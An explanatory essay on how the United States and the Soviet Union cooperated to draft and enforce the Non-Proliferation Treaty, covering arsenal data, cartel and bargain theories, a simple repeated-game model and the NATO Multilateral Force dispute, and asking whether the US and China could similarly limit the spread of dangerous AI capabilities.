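# How the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and whether AI rivals could do the same

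## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the question it raises for AI

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), or NPT, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Under it, five states keep their weapons for the time being and all other parties forgo them. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it jointly, and it entered into force on 5 March 1970. The two countries were Cold War enemies with thousands of warheads each, and both went on building more. Outside the treaty, they also coordinated their nuclear exports and shared intelligence on a suspected bomb programme. Later, the United States and Russia cooperated against nuclear terrorism. Critics called some of this collusion, which is fair if the word means only that rivals coordinated to deny a capability to others.

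The United States and China are now the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and many writers compare their rivalry to the Cold War. Each wants to stay ahead of the other, but both may also have reason to worry about what other states or groups could do with the most dangerous AI capabilities. How much they can learn from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons depends a good deal on what made those weapons hard to get.

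### What a bomb requires

A nuclear bomb gets its energy from fission, in which neutrons split the nuclei of heavy atoms. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. This chain reaction sustains itself when enough fissile material is packed together. Fissile material is plutonium, or uranium enriched enough to sustain the reaction in a bomb.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes two ways of getting fissile material, one of which is to enrich uranium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating the two (enrichment) is difficult and expensive. Fuel for a typical power reactor contains 3.5 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium usually contains 90 per cent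 or more. An operator can reconfigure a commercial plant that enriches uranium for reactors to produce weapons-grade uranium instead.

The other way is to use a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium into plutonium, and then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. Chemical separation is easier because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the spent fuel is so radioactive that workers have to handle it remotely from behind heavy shielding.

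Designing a bomb is easier than obtaining the material for it, though not trivial. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, called obtaining the material "the greatest single obstacle most countries would face". It estimated that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million, and that a larger secret programme would cost 10 to 50 times as much, with no assurance of success. The basic mechanisms of a bomb were widely known by then, and a determined state could reconstruct much of the classified detail with time and money. Designing a first-generation bomb did not require a supercomputer, so according to the study, strict limits on exporting supercomputers would matter little compared with limits on the technology for making the material. As a general rule, it advised governments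 to aim their controls at the steps a newcomer cannot easily master without outside help.

By the end of 1964, five states had got past these obstacles and tested a bomb: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in October 1964.

### The treaty in outline

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text as the United Nations disarmament office publishes it, has eleven articles. Eight of them contain the main commitments:

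- Article I: nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state to get them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states, meaning all the other parties, promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) detects diversion of nuclear material to weapons, and no party may supply them with fissile material or the special equipment for making it unless safeguards apply.
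- Article IV: all parties keep the right to civil nuclear energy and undertake to share equipment, materials and knowledge for it.
- Article V: non-nuclear-weapon states are to have the benefits of any peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, at a price that leaves out the cost of research and development.
- Article VI: every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on disarmament.
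- Article IX: a nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967.
- Article X: a party may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and after 25 years the parties were to decide how long the treaty should last (in May 1995 they extended it indefinitely).

The remaining three deal with regional treaties, with amendments and review conferences, and with official languages.

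A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive's collection placed Articles I and II "at the core of the draft treaty". Article I bans the transfer of nuclear weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", including allies, and the United States and the Soviet Union took years to agree on the wording because of West Germany's place in NATO. Neither article limits how many warheads a nuclear-weapon state may own, and Article VI does little more. Cameron (2020) notes in *What History Can Teach*, an essay on Cold War arms control, that Article VI commits the parties to pursue disarmament measures but not to conclude them, and that the treaty contains no specific steps for reducing arms.

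The cut-off date in Article IX qualified China and France as nuclear-weapon states, although neither joined the treaty for decades. A state that tested later could join only by giving up its bombs. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count nine nuclear-armed states today, and four of them (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) fall outside the treaty's definition.

### Arming and cooperating, 1945–1970

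While the two governments moved towards the treaty, their arsenals grew at a pace that is hard to reconcile with restraint. The American totals are official. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* covers the years to 1961, and NNSA, the US agency that maintains the warheads, has released the later ones. The Soviet totals are estimates, since Moscow has published very little. CNDP, an Indian disarmament group, reproduces them in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* from a table by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

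| Year | Event | US warheads | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States tests the first bomb and drops two on Japan | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | The United States proposes international control of atomic energy (the Baruch Plan), which the Soviet Union rejects | 9 | 0 |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests | 170 | 1 |
| 1952 | Britain tests | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | President Eisenhower offers to share civil nuclear technology ("Atoms for Peace") | 1,169 | 120 |
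| 1957 | The IAEA begins work | 5,543 | 660 |
| 1960 | France tests | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1961 | The UN General Assembly adopts an Irish resolution calling for an agreement against the spread | 22,229 | 2,471 |
| 1963 | The two powers and Britain ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 28,133 | 4,238 |
| 1964 | China tests | 29,463 | 5,221 |
| 1966 | The two powers compromise over NATO's nuclear arrangements | 31,175 | 7,089 |
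| 1968 | The NPT opens for signature on 1 July | 29,561 | 9,399 |
| 1970 | The NPT enters into force on 5 March | 26,008 | 11,643 |

In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union both voted for the treaty in the General Assembly, where it passed by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions, according to the IAEA's bulletin of that year. India, France and Brazil abstained.

Between the test ban and the treaty's entry into force, the Soviet arsenal nearly tripled. The American arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, the year before the signing, and then shrank because the United States was retiring old weapons faster than it made new ones, not because of the treaty. It still built at least 536 warheads in 1968. The Soviet arsenal kept growing until 1986, when it reached an estimated 45,000 warheads. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that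 states have built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, and that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, built about 97 per cent of them.

Many governments without the bomb saw the build-up shown in the table as hypocrisy. Cameron argues that, on the American side, successive administrations expanded and modernised their forces partly to make believable their promise to defend allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Allies that believed the promise had less reason to build their own bombs. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the 1963 test ban could widen the American lead, because the United States was better at the underground tests that remained legal. If Cameron is right, some of the arming helped the cooperation. The argument rests mostly on what American officials thought and said, and it does less to explain why the Soviet Union built so many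 weapons.

### What could spread in AI

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the model performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Writers on AI policy often include danger in the definition. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, uses the term for highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety.

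A third party could obtain such a model, or something close to it, in several ways. It could train its own, which requires compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. It could download an open-weight model, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can copy, run and modify. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only access, the third party could try to steal them. It could also use distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training a second model on them, so that the second acquires some of the first one's abilities.

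Compute seems to be AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Chips are physical objects and few firms can make advanced ones, so researchers who want to borrow from nuclear control usually start with them. But chips emit no radiation that a detector could pick up. The bigger difference is that a state needs more uranium or plutonium for each new bomb, whereas copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. Once a developer puts the weights on the internet, it cannot recall them, and people who download them can skip the training run that a limit on chips would have prevented. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, in a leading study of compute controls, acknowledge both differences and find no direct nuclear parallel for the release of weights.

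Another difference is that companies build most frontier AI models, whereas governments ran the early bomb programmes. An American or Chinese promise not to transfer AI technology would therefore mean little until that government had bound its own firms to it. The two governments have held talks on AI, but these fall well short of an obligation like Article I.

### What researchers have taken from the nuclear precedent

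Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for governing AI, and sorted them by the problem they address.

One body of work comparing AI with nuclear technology looks back to the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible and nobody yet controlled it. Secrecy is a particular concern in this work. Toby Ord, for instance, takes the success of Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, as evidence that an AI developer could not count on keeping its key ideas from rivals for long. A second body of work concerns strategy between great powers, including deterrence and the control of inputs such as chips. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", would have a group of states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that stay out. A third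 concerns international institutions, and its most common model is the IAEA. Most writers who discuss an "IAEA for AI" also stress the model's weaknesses, above all the difficulty of inspecting software. The last covers safety rules within a country and draws more on the regulation of nuclear power stations than on nuclear weapons.

The NPT comes up less often than one might expect. Hatz describes a 2025 work by Boudreaux and colleagues that contrasts the treaty with the Baruch Plan. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have preserved American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more willing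 to build on the treaty, with an "NPT+" that would limit the spread of advanced AI, set rules for its use and share its benefits.

Many critics think the comparison is misleading because AI is a general-purpose technology and a warhead is a weapon. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where the likeness is poor, because it supplies a vocabulary for strategic problems, warns of approaches that have failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This seems right, most clearly for the failures. Arguing that a nuclear success could happen again also requires showing that the conditions behind it are present, and Hatz accepts that copying a policy directly would require a much closer likeness. The figure of 43 does not measure how many researchers find the precedent useful, because the review included only works that set out to draw lessons from it.

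### The question

Can rivals who will not restrain each other still restrain the spread to others?

By 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union had accepted some limits, including the test ban, but none on the size of their arsenals. The NPT barred them from giving nuclear weapons to anyone else but left them free to build as many as they liked. The equivalent for AI would be for the United States and China to keep competing to build the best models while both act to keep certain dangerous capabilities from third parties, whether states or non-state actors (terrorist groups, criminal organisations or individuals acting for no government).

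Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from third parties is a more modest aim than a joint pause in AI development, and two governments could pursue it without trusting each other very much. The United States could refuse West Germany a bomb without changing its own arsenal, but AI rivals would have to restrict their own companies, because publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone, including the rival power and third parties.

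## Finding a danger that both rivals share

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union competed to give nuclear technology away. By the late 1960s they were jointly asking other countries to forgo nuclear weapons. Before that could happen, each government had to decide, for partly different reasons, that the spread of nuclear technology was doing it more harm than good.

### Giving the technology away

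Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, trace the superpowers' early sharing of nuclear technology to their competition for followers. Soviet criticism embarrassed the United States in front of countries it hoped to keep or win over, a tactic they call competitive shaming. Eisenhower responded in 1953 with Atoms for Peace, and Moscow then tried to outdo him with its own sharing programme. Soon afterwards the two powers worked together to create the IAEA and its safeguards. Colgan and Miller argue that they cooperated because sharing the technology had begun to threaten each superpower's dominance over its own followers.

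Soviet help to China went well beyond reactors. According to an account Beijing published in 1963, during a public quarrel with Moscow, the Soviet Union agreed in October 1957 to supply a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. In June 1959 it refused to hand over either, and in 1960 it withdrew its advisers. China continued alone and tested an atomic bomb in October 1964.

The United States also shared more than reactors. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a review in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), writes that the Eisenhower administration began sharing nuclear weapons within NATO after the crises of 1956 and 1957 had badly strained the alliance, partly to head off a fully independent European bomb. The policy instead made western Europeans more interested in nuclear weapons, and a congressional committee that inspected American bases in Europe in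 1960 found that control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak.

### Why each side changed course

The break with China gave Moscow one reason to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. China shared a long border with the Soviet Union, had its own claim to lead the communist world, and was going to have nuclear weapons built partly with Soviet help. But West Germany worried the Soviet leaders more. Nuti quotes a document, found by the historian Balazs Szalontai, in which a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations explained that "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (the Federal Republic of Germany). The diplomat thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but that a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. Soviet interest in a treaty therefore had a lot to do with West Germany, an American ally, and with American plans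 such as the Multilateral Force (MLF), a proposed NATO nuclear fleet whose mixed crews would include West Germans.

Washington was worried about more countries than Moscow was. After the Chinese test, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, discussed them with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Rusk mentioned that Sweden and Switzerland had kept open their right to build a bomb when they signed the 1963 test ban. He added that the French prime minister had recently said a country able to make nuclear weapons was almost obliged to do so, and that the Chinese test had raised questions in India and Japan.

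In November 1964 President Johnson asked ten people from outside his administration what the United States should do about the spread of nuclear weapons. Historians usually call their Committee on Nuclear Proliferation the Gilpatric Committee, after its chairman, the former deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric. The committee, which reported on 21 January 1965, found officials divided over whether they could stop the spread and how much they should give up to try.

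The committee rejected the tempting policy of letting India or Japan build bombs to offset China's. It thought an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably lead Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to make similar decisions, and that it would then be unrealistic to expect West Germany not to build its own.

Another possibility was to accept the spread and stay out of other countries' nuclear wars. According to Time's *Nuclear Proliferation* (1965), William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, replied that the United States could stay out only by renouncing its commitments all over the world. The committee also foresaw pressure to retreat into isolation, and thought that even an isolated United States would face small new arsenals that could kill millions of Americans.

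The committee's proposals would have required sacrifices from the United States. It wanted the government to put strong pressure on allies and friends, including West Germany, Japan, Israel and Sweden, to join a treaty, and to prepare economic penalties in advance that were severe enough to reverse a decision to build a bomb. It did not want work on the treaty to wait until NATO's nuclear plans were settled. Because other countries would not go without nuclear weapons for ever while the superpowers continued their arms race, it also recommended offering the Soviet Union large joint cuts in strategic forces, perhaps 30 per cent.

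Johnson's government did not agree to all of this. On the day of the report, McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, warned him that Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The White House kept the report secret and never formally issued the order that the committee had drafted to carry it out.

The committee was guessing about Soviet intentions. It believed that Moscow "probably" shared the American interest, since the Soviet Union's own neighbours were increasingly able to build bombs, and it hoped that the leaders who had just replaced Khrushchev would review his policy. The guess turned out to be right, although the two governments mostly feared different countries. A general ban would cover West Germany, which worried Moscow, as well as India, Japan and the others, which worried Washington.

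### Three explanations of the turn

The simplest explanation is that both governments came to see new nuclear states as a danger to themselves. *The Good Old Days of the Cold War* (2018), an essay Potter and Bidgood based on their book about the cooperation, reports that senior officials on the two sides regarded each other as genuine partners in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, even in some of the worst periods of the Cold War. The two governments cooperated on problems where neither had an ally to discipline. In the late 1970s, for example, they spent two years drafting a ban on radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Potter and Bidgood also stress personal trust. Roland Timerbaev and George Bunn, who negotiated the NPT for the Soviet Union and the United States, settled a point about the scope of inspections during a hike near Geneva.

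Nuti argues that the common danger grew in the early 1960s because Soviet missiles could now reach American cities. Before then, the Soviet Union could do little damage to American territory, so lending nuclear weapons to allies strengthened NATO at small risk. Afterward, an ally that started a nuclear exchange might draw a Soviet strike on the United States. Nuti calls this strategic parity and mutual vulnerability, though "vulnerability" seems the better word, because the American stockpile was still more than five times the Soviet one in 1964. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, 2023) cites an American intelligence estimate from the time of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike.

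A less flattering explanation is that the superpowers were protecting a duopoly. A state with even a few bombs can deter a much stronger one, so every new nuclear power would have reduced what the two largest could make others do. The Gilpatric Committee warned that American "diplomatic and military influence would wane". The historian Francis Gavin, introducing Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015), also concludes that the two colluded out of national interest, against friend and foe alike. This explains the treaty's lopsided terms very well, but it explains the timing less well. The superpowers had most to protect in the 1950s, before France and China tested, yet they were sharing nuclear technology with other countries then.

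The desire to control allies may explain the delay. An ally without a bomb depends on its patron for protection and usually has to give something in return, such as political support, so getting a bomb makes it freer to disagree. France tested in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966, and China had become an open rival of the Soviet Union by the time it tested. Each superpower may have first hoped that nuclear-armed allies would strengthen its side and then found them harder to manage, which would help explain why both changed policy in the 1960s.

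### A cartel that rests on a bargain

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a theory on this last explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They use a game-theoretic model to show how coercion and consent could support each other, and argue that the two views behind most earlier accounts of the NPT are incomplete. These are the "cartel" view, that the superpowers imposed the treaty on everyone else, and the "grand bargain" view, that other states accepted it in return for civil nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament.

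Most states in the model would rather forgo the bomb, provided others do too, than live in a world full of nuclear powers, so they comply willingly as long as they expect the rest to comply. A few states want the bomb whatever others do. If nobody stops them, their neighbours lose their reason to abstain and the arrangement can collapse. The superpowers can coerce a handful of holdouts but not dozens, so coercion works only because most states have already agreed. The superpowers must also act together. Otherwise a state under pressure from one could turn to the other for help, and the first would lose an ally without stopping it from getting the bomb.

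Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on particular states. They think the two could have pushed for a treaty as early as the 1950s but didn't because each still expected to gain from letting certain client states have the bomb. Dealing with France and China then changed both superpowers' minds.

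There is good evidence that the superpowers colluded. Coe and Vaynman document collusion in both the negotiation and the enforcement of the treaty, and they find support for their predictions in a data set of how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join or comply. Nuti disputes much of the theory but agrees that the superpowers colluded once they had settled the wording of Article I.

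Their account of how cooperation began is less convincing. The Soviet Union refused China the sample bomb in June 1959, before France had tested and more than five years before China did, so it cannot have been acting on experience with a nuclear-armed ally. At most, it anticipated the trouble. Nuti argues that Germany was the main Soviet concern throughout, and that the quarrel with China mattered chiefly because it made Moscow keener to stabilise Europe. Elisabeth Roehrlich, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, asks how the creation of the IAEA and the 1963 test ban fit an account in which cooperation starts in the mid-1960s. Colgan and Miller suggest a partial answer, since they find that worry about losing control of followers already mattered in the 1950s. If so, the superpowers already knew of the problem and began to give it more weight in the 1960s.

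The superpowers also enforced non-proliferation less consistently than a theory of steady collusion would predict. When India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might be useful against China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the American defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of his government's objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Nuti concludes that both superpowers treated non-proliferation as something to pursue only when nothing more urgent was at stake.

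The bargain half of the theory has held up better. Eliza Gheorghe, writing in Gavin and colleagues' forum, is persuaded by Dane Swango's argument that Article IV, the promise of civil technology, was a small concession for the United States because it continued an existing policy. That fits poorly with the popular version of the bargain. It matters less for Coe and Vaynman's account, in which states comply mainly because they do not want their neighbours to have the bomb.

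### The choice as a game

A simple game with invented payoffs shows how two rivals can both dislike the spread of nuclear weapons and still cause it. Each rival has one ally that wants a bomb, and the rival can either permit or refuse it. A rival gains 2 if its own ally gets a bomb, because its side becomes stronger, and loses 5 if the other rival's ally gets one. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

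| | Soviet Union refuses | Soviet Union permits |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refuses** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **United States permits** | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If the Soviet Union refuses, the United States gets 0 by refusing and 2 by permitting. If the Soviet Union permits, the United States gets −5 by refusing and −3 by permitting. Permitting is better in both cases, and the same is true for the Soviet Union. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both permit and get −3, although each would get 0 if both refused.

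Now suppose they face the choice every year, with no known last year. Each follows a simple rule: refuse for as long as the other has refused, and permit for ever once it has not. How well this works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. Keeping to the rule gives a rival 0 every year. Breaking it gives 2 this year and −3 in every later year, which is worth

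2 − 3δ/(1 − δ).

Breaking the rule does not pay if this comes to 0 or less, which means 3δ ≥ 2(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.4. A government that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's will therefore keep the rule. It only has to expect its rival to retaliate, not trust its rival's good intentions. In general, the threshold is the gain from an ally getting the bomb divided by the loss from the rival's ally getting it, which here is 2/5.

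Suppose instead that a patron loses 1 when its ally gets the bomb, because the ally stops taking its advice. If the rival refuses its own ally, permitting gives the patron −1 and refusing gives 0. If the rival permits, the payoffs are −6 for permitting and −5 for refusing. Refusing is better either way, so the dilemma disappears. This is a simple version of the control-over-allies explanation. The Gilpatric Committee's argument about a chain reaction has the same effect, because if an Indian bomb leads to Pakistani and Egyptian ones, the apparent gain from allowing it shrinks and may become a loss.

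The simple game's biggest omission is that a country that has built a bomb rarely gives it up. In the game, a rival can refuse this year after permitting last year, so two governments could return to refusing after a mistake. In reality, retaliation based on a false alarm would create a new nuclear state, probably for good. The game also leaves out the time it takes to build a bomb. Suppose the rival notices nothing until the first ally has its bomb, and its own ally then needs five years to catch up. The side that broke the rule gains 2 a year for those five years before it starts losing 3 a year. Refusal then holds only if δ⁵ ≥ 0.4, so the yearly discount factor must be at least about 0.83. Cooperation is much easier to sustain if the rival learns of a programme years before the first test.

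The allies in the game also do as they are told, whereas France and China built bombs against their patrons' wishes. The game gives both rivals the same payoffs, but Moscow feared a West German bomb far more than Washington feared one in, say, Poland. If a Soviet ally's bomb had lowered the United States' payoff by only 1, the United States would have been better off with both rivals permitting their allies' bombs than with both refusing, and repeating the game would not have helped. Washington would have needed reasons of its own to refuse. By 1965 it had some, because its advisers expected each new nuclear state to prompt others to build bombs, and it was already having trouble with France.

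### Whether AI gives the rivals such a danger

Like the superpowers in the 1950s, Washington and Beijing both seem to gain by spreading their technology. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department rescinded a Biden-era rule on the export of AI chips two days before it would have taken effect, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Under its AI Action Plan that July, the United States set out to export chips, models and software together to friendly countries.

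China has made offers too. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for international cooperation and technology sharing, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Six months earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Tencent and Huawei had all made available within weeks. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) are deeply suspicious of China's offers. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, they describe the proposed organisation as a way for Beijing to write the rules while getting the technology to itself and its allies faster.

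This looks much like the shaming and outbidding that Colgan and Miller describe, without the joint safeguards that followed. It may also be harder to control later. A country that imports a reactor still needs fuel and spare parts, so the supplier can ask for inspections in return, whereas a country that downloads an open-weight model needs nothing more from the developer. The developer's home country may gain some goodwill and influence over technical standards, but it gives up most of its ability to impose conditions. Selling access to a model that stays on the developer's servers is closer to supplying a reactor.

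It is less clear that the two governments fear the same third parties. Washington worries about some other states' AI, and Dodge and Hochberg want strict controls on exports to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But China is the rival, and the other three are its partners. Such controls resemble the American attempt to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union in the 1940s, when the two had no common interest in denial, rather than the later effort to keep it from West Germany. Neither Dodge and Hochberg nor Kissinger and Allison name a third country whose AI both governments would want to hold back.

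For most AI models, the United States and China may not face a dilemma. If Indonesia adopts a Chinese model, the United States loses sales and some influence, and China loses about as much if Indonesia adopts an American one. But each country could easily gain more from supplying its own customers than it loses when the other does the same. If so, both would be better off if both allowed these sales than if both refused, and they would gain nothing from a joint restriction.

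The case for a shared danger is much stronger for a few capabilities that terrorists or criminals could use. Kissinger and Allison raise the possibility that small groups could make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers. Cyberattacks are a more immediate example. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Much of that software runs in both countries, so a criminal group with such a model could threaten both, whichever country the model came from. This resembles the version of the game in which an ally's bomb hurts its own patron. Anthropic gave early access only to selected defenders, but it did so by its own choice and not under an agreement between governments.

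Fear of non-state actors might be enough to produce a restriction that also covers most states. If Washington and Beijing both kept a dangerous model's weights off the internet because of terrorists, they would also keep the weights from most other governments, even if they had not agreed that any of those governments was a threat.

Kissinger, a former secretary of state, and Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, think the United States and China already share this interest. They describe the Cold War superpowers as "duopolists" who both stood to lose if other states or terrorists got nuclear weapons. They argue that only the United States and China have the people, institutions and computing capacity to train the most advanced models, so the two countries have a short time to set limits. They dismiss a pause or a global authority, because no great power has ever given up a technology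 that a rival might use to threaten its survival. Instead, they propose that the two presidents meet, compare their views of the risks, and explain what each is doing to stop its companies from exporting those risks.

They admit that private firms lead AI development, that AI is hard to observe, and that it advances too fast for negotiations lasting decades. The speed is a serious problem because nearly 19 years passed between the first Soviet nuclear test and the signing of the NPT. Their argument shows that the United States and China would both suffer if dangerous AI spread, but not that the Chinese leadership believes this.

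Dodge and Hochberg think that Beijing would sign an agreement in order to cheat. They say China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They expect that American courts would enforce AI rules at home, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China followed them. They also argue that slowing everyone else would help China catch up, since it is behind in the most advanced models and the hardware to run them. In their view, inspectors could not check compliance, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They treat Atoms for Peace as a warning, since some of the technology it shared and the people it trained ended up in weapons programmes. They note that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the paper containing these last two points. They recommend that the United States and its allies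 deny adversaries chips and chipmaking tools, and move as fast as possible.

Most of this counts against the two countries agreeing to limit their own AI. An agreement to withhold something from third parties needs less trust if supplying them would also hurt the supplier. Dodge and Hochberg themselves call finding a way to control the spread of cutting-edge capability "incredibly important". Their distrust is harder to answer where China gains from the spread, as it may with open-weight models. A country whose companies are behind gives away less by publishing their models, and doing so undercuts the leader's business. Beijing would hold a model back only if it believed the model threatened China too.

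Julia Macdonald, reviewing Coe and Vaynman in the 2017 forum, asked whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. Even for nuclear weapons, the signs are mixed. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that cooperation still serves American, Russian and Chinese interests, but that competition among the three is eroding the non-proliferation system. Potter and Bidgood suggested that Washington and Moscow restart cooperation by jointly assessing proliferation threats to see where their interests still coincide. Washington and Beijing could do the same for AI, one capability at a time, before either had to promise anything. Each would probably hold back what it knew about its own best models, but they could still learn whether there was any capability both would prefer no one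 else had.

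## Settling the rivals' own dispute first: Germany and the treaty's ban on transfers

By 1965 both superpowers wanted a treaty, but they could not agree on its first article because of the Multilateral Force (MLF), a planned NATO fleet that might have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. Until they settled this dispute about their own alliances, they were in a poor position to ask anything of India or Japan.

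### What each capital wanted from the fleet

NATO already shared nuclear weapons in a limited way. The United States first stationed them in Europe in 1954 and had thousands there by 1960. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) explains that American forces kept the warheads, while allied forces had aircraft and missiles that could deliver them. The allies could use the warheads only if the American president released them in a war. Officials called some of these arrangements "two-key" because the host government also had to agree.

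In December 1960 the United States went further and offered NATO five submarines armed with Polaris missiles, according to Selezneva's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*. President Kennedy later replaced the submarines with surface ships, which sailors from several countries would crew together. The American president would keep a veto over firing the missiles. The State Department hoped this would give the West Germans enough of a say to stop them from wanting their own bomb. The Defense Department thought the extra missiles were unnecessary, and Kennedy seems to have had doubts too.

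West Germany was the only strong supporter among the allies. It had renounced making nuclear weapons in 1954, but it did not want to give up access to them permanently. *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American briefing paper, traced this reluctance to German reunification, which Moscow still opposed. Bonn saw little reason to give up the nuclear option while getting nothing in return.

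Moscow did not believe that the American veto would last. In April 1963 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted that West Germany would first press for majority voting in the force and so "eliminate the US veto". Some Soviet allies were more alarmed than Moscow was. According to Alberque, Nikita Khrushchev told them in October 1963 that he could accept NATO's arrangements if a treaty constrained West Germany. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected fiercely and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name. A year later Khrushchev fell from power, and his successors took a harder line.

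By then the fleet was in trouble for reasons that had little to do with Moscow. France opposed it, and Britain proposed a different force that suited Bonn no better. The West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, unsettled the other allies by suggesting that Bonn and Washington might share weapons on their own if NATO could not agree. In December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to join. The following spring Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed a committee in which allies would help to plan nuclear strategy without owning any weapons. Officials called this the "software" solution and the fleet the "hardware" one.

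Johnson could have ended the matter there, but he did not want to humiliate Bonn, and the fleet's supporters in the State Department kept working on it. The plan delayed the treaty by almost two more years, though hardly anyone still expected the fleet to be built.

### The drafts of 1965

The United States presented a draft treaty on 17 August 1965 and the Soviet Union presented its own on 24 September. Both banned the transfer of nuclear weapons to states without them. They differed over what counted as a transfer, what counted as control, and whether anything short of control should be banned too.

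The American draft forbade transferring weapons "into the national control of any non-nuclear State", whether directly or through an alliance. Because the ban covered only "national" control, it would not apply to a jointly owned fleet, which no single country would control. The Soviet draft closed that gap by forbidding transfer to groups of states as well as to individual states.

For the Americans, control meant the power to fire. Their draft barred any step that would increase the number of states and organisations with "independent power to use nuclear weapons". A fleet that needed the president's consent to fire would not have counted. The clause limited only the total, so a European force that replaced the British or French one would also have been legal. The Soviet draft treated control more broadly, as covering the placement of weapons as well as their use. It forbade giving that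 control to the soldiers of a non-nuclear state, even if they served under an alliance's command.

The Soviet draft also denied non-nuclear states "the right to participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons", which Soviet diplomats usually called "access". The American draft had no equivalent clause. Spurgeon Keeny, who worked on the subject at the White House, warned that he would read the clause as a ban on NATO's existing arrangements. He also saw a possible trade in which Moscow would give up the clause and Washington the MLF.

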